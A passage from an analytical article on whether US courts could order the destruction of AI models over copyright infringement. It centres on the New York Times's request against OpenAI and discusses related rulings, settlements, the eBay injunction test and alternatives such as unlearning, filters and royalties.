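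Ross may also have very little left to destroy. It closed its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Thomson Reuters got its competitor off the market four years before any court found that Ross had infringed. Legal costs can force a startup to close much more easily than they can OpenAI or Microsoft.

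### Refused injunctions

Two other rulings concern injunctions against developers of generative AI. Neither plaintiff got one, though the reasons were quite different.

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, several music publishers sued over song lyrics that Anthropic had used to train its Claude models. They asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. Anthropic agreed to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from printing lyrics, so Judge Eumi Lee had to rule only on whether to bar the company from training future models on the publishers' songs. In March 2025, she declined to do so.

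The publishers' complaint listed about 500 songs, but they wanted the order to cover a much larger, changing catalogue, and Lee did not see how Anthropic could tell what it was allowed to use. The publishers also failed to show that they would probably suffer harm that money could not repair, which a preliminary injunction requires. They said that unlicensed training was damaging the market for licences, but Lee replied that this assumed a right to charge for training when nobody had yet decided whether training was fair use. If they did lose licence fees, Anthropic could pay them later.

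The publishers did not ask Lee to order a model deleted, and she ruled long before trial. A court considering destruction will already have rejected fair use, so part of her reasoning will no longer apply. Her point about licence fees is harder for the Times to answer, because it has licensed its journalism to AI companies and is also seeking damages. The scope problem could also come up again, because "all GPT or other LLM models" does not name particular models.

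The dismissal of *Raw Story v. OpenAI* has less bearing on model destruction than it might seem. Raw Story and AlterNet, two online news outlets, accused OpenAI of removing authors' names, titles and copyright notices from their articles before training on them. A section of the Copyright Act can forbid such removal, but it is separate from copyright infringement, which the outlets did not allege. Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the suit in November 2024 because the outlets had not shown that the removal had injured them, so they had no standing (the right to bring a claim in federal court).

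To get an injunction, the plaintiffs also had to show a substantial risk of future harm. McMahon thought ChatGPT was unlikely to reproduce one of their articles, given how much other material OpenAI had used. The Times is in a stronger position because it is suing over the copying itself and has examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles. Still, the ruling gives some idea of how a judge might respond to a publisher that wants an injunction but has no examples of the model reproducing its work.

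Judges outside the United States have not gone further, not even in GEMA's case in Munich.

### What developers have agreed to destroy

The largest copyright settlement with an AI developer required the destruction of copies of books, not models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books and scanning printed books the company had bought were fair use, but that downloading pirated copies and keeping them in a permanent library was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works.

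Under the settlement, Anthropic also had to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and the copies it had made from those files. It had 30 days from the final judgment to do this, but could keep anything it was legally required to preserve as evidence. It did not have to delete any version of Claude. The authors gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, but not claims over what its models might produce.

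The settlement gave the authors roughly what they could have expected under section 503(b) if they had won at trial, because the pirated files were infringing copies but Alsup had already ruled that the training was lawful. He had assumed, for the sake of argument, that the models kept compressed copies of the books. He still found the training lawful, partly because the authors had not claimed that Claude gave users infringing text. A plaintiff who proves memorization can therefore still fail to get a model destroyed, although Alsup's decision does not bind the court in New York.

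Record companies have negotiated terms that affect models. Universal, Warner and Sony sued the music generators Suno and Udio in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the next month. When Warner and Suno announced their agreement, they said Suno would release licensed models in 2026 and then deprecate its existing ones. Udio planned a new service trained on licensed music. It kept its old service running in the meantime, but users could no longer download the songs they made.

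A company that deprecates a model stops offering it but can keep the weights. To customers, this looks much the same as deletion. Unless the contract forbids it, the company could restore the model if the agreement ended, compare new models with it, or use its songs to train a replacement. The announcements did not mention deleting weights, but the full agreements are confidential and may contain stricter terms.

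This kind of withdrawal also suits a developer far better than destruction would. Suno could choose when to retire its models and have replacements ready, and it got a licence. Roberts suggests that media companies may ask for strong remedies simply to force negotiations. If that is the Times's aim, it could gain a good deal from its request even if no judge grants it.

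## If a court has the power, should it use it?

Section 503(b) lets a judge order destruction but does not say when a judge should. Courts use the same test as for a permanent injunction, according to Wilf-Townsend, who cites a 2012 decision from Connecticut and a 2023 decision from California. The test comes from *eBay v. MercExchange*, a patent case that the Supreme Court decided in 2006. A plaintiff has to show that:

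- it has suffered an irreparable injury;
- money would not adequately compensate it;
- the balance of hardships between the two sides favours an injunction;
- an injunction would not harm the public interest.

This leaves the judge a lot of room, and Wilf-Townsend thinks the decision amounts to a basic policy judgment. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) notes that US courts do not presume irreparable harm in copyright cases. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, says that courts generally do grant permanent injunctions when a defendant has infringed and threatens to continue. But an order to stop infringing bars only unlawful conduct, whereas deleting a model also ends its lawful uses.

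Section 503(b) does not bar courts from destroying a model because it has lawful uses. Under the *eBay* test, a judge would weigh those uses and milder remedies against other considerations. Soon after the Times sued, a law professor wrote in The Conversation that courts can order destruction only if it would not prevent lawful activities and is "the only remedy" that could prevent infringement. If both conditions were binding, the Times would almost certainly fail, because people use ChatGPT for countless things unrelated to newspapers. But neither condition appears in the statute. They probably describe the easy cases rather than limit every case. The professor's own example is a counterfeiter's master disc for pressing pirated records, which the counterfeiter has no legitimate reason to keep.

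Courts have ordered the destruction of items used to make infringing copies. In 1952, a federal court in New York held that the song "I Love You, Yes I Do" infringed "Tonight He Sailed Again". According to Cronin, it ordered the destruction of the masters used to make the infringing copies, in addition to damages, profits and legal fees. In *Duchess Music Corporation v. Stern*, decided under the previous Copyright Act, an appeals court reversed an order to return seized materials to a defendant who planned to keep duplicating the plaintiffs' music.

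A valuable artwork is a closer comparison for a language model. The artist Richard Prince used Patrick Cariou's photographs of Jamaican Rastafarians in a series of collages, and sales brought in almost $11 million. The trial judge ordered Prince to hand over the unsold works for Cariou to destroy or deal with as he chose. Much of the criticism of the ruling was about this remedy, according to *Creative Destruction in Cariou v. Prince* (Enriquez, 2014). In 2013 the federal appeals court for New York reversed most of the ruling and agreed with both sides that destroying the art would be against the public interest.

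McCutcheon, in *When Copyright Remedies Destroy Art*, points out that destroying a counterfeit matters little, but destroying a unique artwork means losing it forever. A model falls between the two. OpenAI could train a replacement, but training would be expensive and the new model would not be quite the same.

### The case for destruction

If OpenAI lost, paid damages and deleted its training sets but kept its models, it would still have most of what it wanted the articles for. Wilf-Townsend argues that deleting only the data is a weak deterrent, because companies take data to use it. They can also use their existing models to help train the next ones. The law professor Tiffany Li uses the term "algorithmic shadow" for what data leaves behind in a model.

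Supporters of the FTC's deletion orders make much the same argument. Slaughter wanted the orders to show companies that collecting data illegally to train AI was "not worth it". Jevan Hutson and Ben Winters think deletion discourages companies from taking data indiscriminately and gives enforcers more power against large technology firms.

A big enough fine would deter companies as well as deletion would, but Wilf-Townsend sees no particular reason to think that the damages courts now award would be that big. A developer that expects to pay a few billion dollars can treat that as a cost of building a model. Once it has paid for past infringement, it can keep running the model, and any harm continues. Deletion is also simpler for a judge, who does not have to put a price on the harm or supervise the company's software for years.

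Copyright law already partly addresses the complaint that developers keep their gains. Under section 504 of the Act, as printed in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, a copyright owner can recover its own losses and the infringer's profits from the infringement. The owner only has to prove the infringer's gross revenue. The infringer then has to prove its expenses and how much of the profit came from sources other than the copyrighted work. That would be difficult for OpenAI, since it is hard to tell how much any one source contributed to a model. But the award would not stop OpenAI from earning money with the same model afterwards.

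### How much of the model is at stake?

Wilf-Townsend objects to deletion mainly because it can be far out of proportion to the wrong. Under the FTC's "in whole or in part" wording, one 500-word blog post used unlawfully could lead to the deletion of a model worth billions. The FTC's supporters call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement, but ordinary disgorgement takes only the profit that came from the wrongdoing.

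Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens, or 0.000009% of the 13 trillion on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. If training on them had been illegal, the offence would have contributed very little to GPT-4, which could still have written code and translated documents without them.

The newspapers' share of the training data is much larger than Shakespeare's but still small. If each of the 10.8 million articles at issue were 1,000 tokens long, they would total 10.8 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token training set. The Times published only some of those articles, so its own share would be smaller.

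The number of tokens is a crude measure of value because, as Wilf-Townsend notes, quality matters too. A publisher could reasonably say that a model learns more from an edited investigation than from an average web page. But even if news were worth ten times as much per token as everything else, the articles would account for only about 1% of the model's value.

Statutory damages could still be enormous. They run from $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, however many times the defendant copied the work. For 10.8 million works, the total would be between $8.1 billion and $1.62 trillion.

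However, the Act treats all the parts of a compilation as one work. If a newspaper registered each day's issue as a compilation, a court might count each issue as one work. If each issue had 200 articles (again, only as an illustration), the 10.8 million articles would become 54,000 works, and the range would fall to between $40.5 million and $8.1 billion.

Such different totals could affect the argument over destruction. A publisher that had won several billion dollars would struggle to argue that money was inadequate. An award of $40 million would hardly trouble OpenAI, so the newspapers could more plausibly argue that they needed a stronger remedy, but the *eBay* question is whether money would compensate them, not whether it would hurt OpenAI.

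Samuelson thinks extremely large awards would be hard to justify, because the actual harm from training on works from the open internet may be tiny. The statute's only guidance is that an award should be "just", and the parties have a right to have a jury set the amount.

Samuelson also lists considerations that may weigh against destruction itself: the non-infringing works in the training data, the money invested in the model and the effect on the public. Roberts similarly writes that complete destruction "in most cases, would exceed the taint", and argues that a judge should erase only what has a causal link to the infringed material. Roberts also opposes using erasure as punishment, because punishing a defendant would require the protections of criminal procedure.

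Roberts thinks partial destruction, "to the extent feasible", may be warranted if OpenAI used the articles unlawfully. Nobody can pick out the weights that hold one newspaper's articles, so partial destruction might have to mean deleting some models and keeping others.

### A test for deletion, applied to the Times

Wilf-Townsend suggests that a judge first roughly estimate how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, deletion is probably appropriate. If not, the judge should look at how culpable the defendant was, how the hardships compare, and whether a milder order would work.

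The value of its data is a weak point in the Times's request for deletion, at least when that request is considered alone. Wilf-Townsend accepts that deletion might be justified if OpenAI had infringed copyright in huge portions of its training data, and that many small harms to different people can add up. The request would therefore be stronger if a court considered it together with the claims of book authors and other publishers.

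Culpability is less clear. Wilf-Townsend compares an innocent developer to a landowner who mistakenly builds slightly over a neighbour's boundary. If the intrusion is small and expensive to remove, courts usually let the building stand and make the owner pay. They still order removal in many other cases, partly because the builder is the one who broke the law.

OpenAI deliberately took the newspapers' articles, but it says it thought the law allowed it to train on them. Legal uncertainty counts in a developer's favour under this test, and both Judge Alsup and the Department of Justice have since taken OpenAI's side on training in general. The Times has a better argument about models that OpenAI trained after December 2023, because by then OpenAI certainly knew of the newspaper's claim.

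On hardship, OpenAI would lose its most valuable assets, and many other people would lose a tool they rely on. When The Conversation published its article, 100 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI now has 1.2 billion weekly users in all, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). If OpenAI is right that verbatim copying is very rare, any harm it does to the Times is much smaller. The newspaper may lose more from readers getting their news from ChatGPT, but much of that news comes from web searches, which a new model could do just as well.

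The balance would be different for old models. If OpenAI has withdrawn the versions of GPT-4 that printed Times articles, deleting them would do it little harm, so a judge who wanted to grant part of the request could start with those. The Times would gain little beyond ensuring that OpenAI could not bring those versions back or use them to train other models.

OpenAI and Microsoft have publicly argued about fair use, not remedies. This is natural at this stage, since a win on fair use would make the question of destruction irrelevant. The Department of Justice, which supports them, has gone a little further in a footnote opposing any order that would cut off a model's outputs in general. Roberts expects OpenAI to argue that its transformative goals far outweigh the harm to publishers, and thinks past offers to license the material make it harder to call that harm irreparable.

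### Milder orders

Under a 2011 appeals court ruling that Wilf-Townsend cites, an injunction should be no broader than necessary to cure the harm from the violation. The ruling came from the court that hears appeals from Judge Stein's decisions, so he would have to consider whether a remedy short of deletion would be enough.

The cheapest option is an output filter, which would block copied passages before they reach the user. OpenAI could also fine-tune the model, giving it some extra training to make it less likely to produce those passages. Both methods stop the common ways of getting a passage out of a model, but a determined user may find another, and both can make the model less useful for lawful purposes. A filter would also leave any copy in the weights untouched.

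Unlearning would alter the trained model's weights to remove the influence of particular texts, without retraining from scratch. In a 2024 test that Wilf-Townsend cites, Weijia Shi and colleagues found that unlearning methods generally failed to stop models from leaking information about the data they were supposed to remove, and could make the models perform worse. The methods may have improved since then, but it would still be hard for OpenAI to prove that an article was gone, because failing to extract it from the model is only weak evidence that it was removed.

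Retraining without the articles is more thorough, but Wilf-Townsend puts the cost of training a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI would also have to find copies of the articles on other websites, since removing everything from nytimes.com would miss them.

If the newspapers supplied only 0.1% of the data, a model retrained without their articles would probably be about as good as the old one. OpenAI would have wasted a lot of computing, and the Times would face much the same competitor as before. A court could avoid most of this waste by letting OpenAI keep running its existing models but barring it from using the articles in future ones, much as the FTC did with Amazon's Alexa recordings.

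A judge could instead let OpenAI keep the models and pay a continuing royalty. In Wilf-Townsend's version, the developer pays each time its model generates something similar enough to a protected work. The judge could set the fee above the actual harm, which would give the company a reason to reduce such outputs by whatever method works best. But someone would have to decide whether an 80% or a 90% match triggers the fee, and then detect the matches among an enormous number of private conversations.

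A royalty for training would be easier to calculate, and the Times's existing licences would give some idea of the price. But the royalty would cover only the copyright owners in the lawsuit. In 2024 Samuelson found no collecting society with permission from all the affected owners, so a court could not simply tell OpenAI to get a licence from a collecting society.

A judge could also order deletion but delay it by, say, a year, so that OpenAI had time to train a replacement or buy a licence. Users would lose very little. But OpenAI would keep earning money from the model in the meantime, and by the deadline it might be about to retire the model anyway. OpenAI went from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-6 Astra in less than three years.

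### Copies and successors

A deletion order works only if the defendant has all the copies. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, and court orders generally do not bind people outside the lawsuit. Wilf-Townsend notes that an order against Meta would not cover the millions of copies of its Llama models held by others. Samuelson makes the same point about Stable Diffusion, but adds that a court could still make Stability AI destroy its own copies and stop using the model.

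OpenAI keeps the weights of its main commercial models private, so this is less of a problem for the Times. It is still a problem with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on WebText and published in 2019.

Wilf-Townsend is unsure how the publication of a model's weights should affect a judge's decision. Deletion does less good if copies are already widespread, but it also seems unfair to spare a developer because it distributed its model more widely. A rule that protected published models from deletion would also favor developers who publish their weights, even though they may face a greater risk of liability.

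Successor models are a bigger gap in the Times's request. Developers can train a new model partly on an older model's outputs. If OpenAI trained a model on GPT-4's outputs and then deleted GPT-4, the new model would keep some of what GPT-4 had learned. The request covers models that "incorporate Times Works", and a model trained only on GPT-4's summaries and answers might not incorporate any. Some of those outputs could contain memorized passages, but the Times would have to extract them from the new model and prove its case again.

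A judge could try to close this gap with an FTC-style order requiring OpenAI to delete every model derived from GPT-4. That would worsen the problem of proportion, because each generation would derive less from the newspapers' work than the one before. The order would also have to rely on the "poisonous tree" theory to cover any model that had not memorized an article.

### Destruction as a bargaining chip

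If the Times won a deletion order, OpenAI might avoid deleting anything by paying the newspaper not to enforce it. Both would gain from a deal if the models were worth more to OpenAI than their destruction was worth to the Times. Wilf-Townsend thinks such a deal is reasonable when a model owes most of its value to the plaintiff's data. But a plaintiff that supplied a tiny fraction of the data could demand a price based on the value of the whole model.

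Economists and lawyers call this hold-up. *More Property Rules than Property?* (Ard, 2019) describes it as a general problem with injunctions in patent and copyright law, especially for projects that involve several parties' rights. It suggests that courts could reduce the problem by awarding money instead. A language model involves the rights of millions of people. If OpenAI paid the Times to keep a model, the next publisher could make the same threat.

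Roberts is more sympathetic to the tactic, since a negotiated licence could be good for both sides. A detailed settlement would also be easier to comply with than a court order to erase something, and would give judges more time to work out how to use such a strong remedy. Roberts thinks destruction will be essential if talks keep failing and developers keep testing the limits of the law because they expect the other remedies to be weak.

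The pressure the demand puts on OpenAI depends on whether its lawyers think a judge might grant it. If courts adopted something like Wilf-Townsend's test, a publisher with a small share of the training data would have much less bargaining power.
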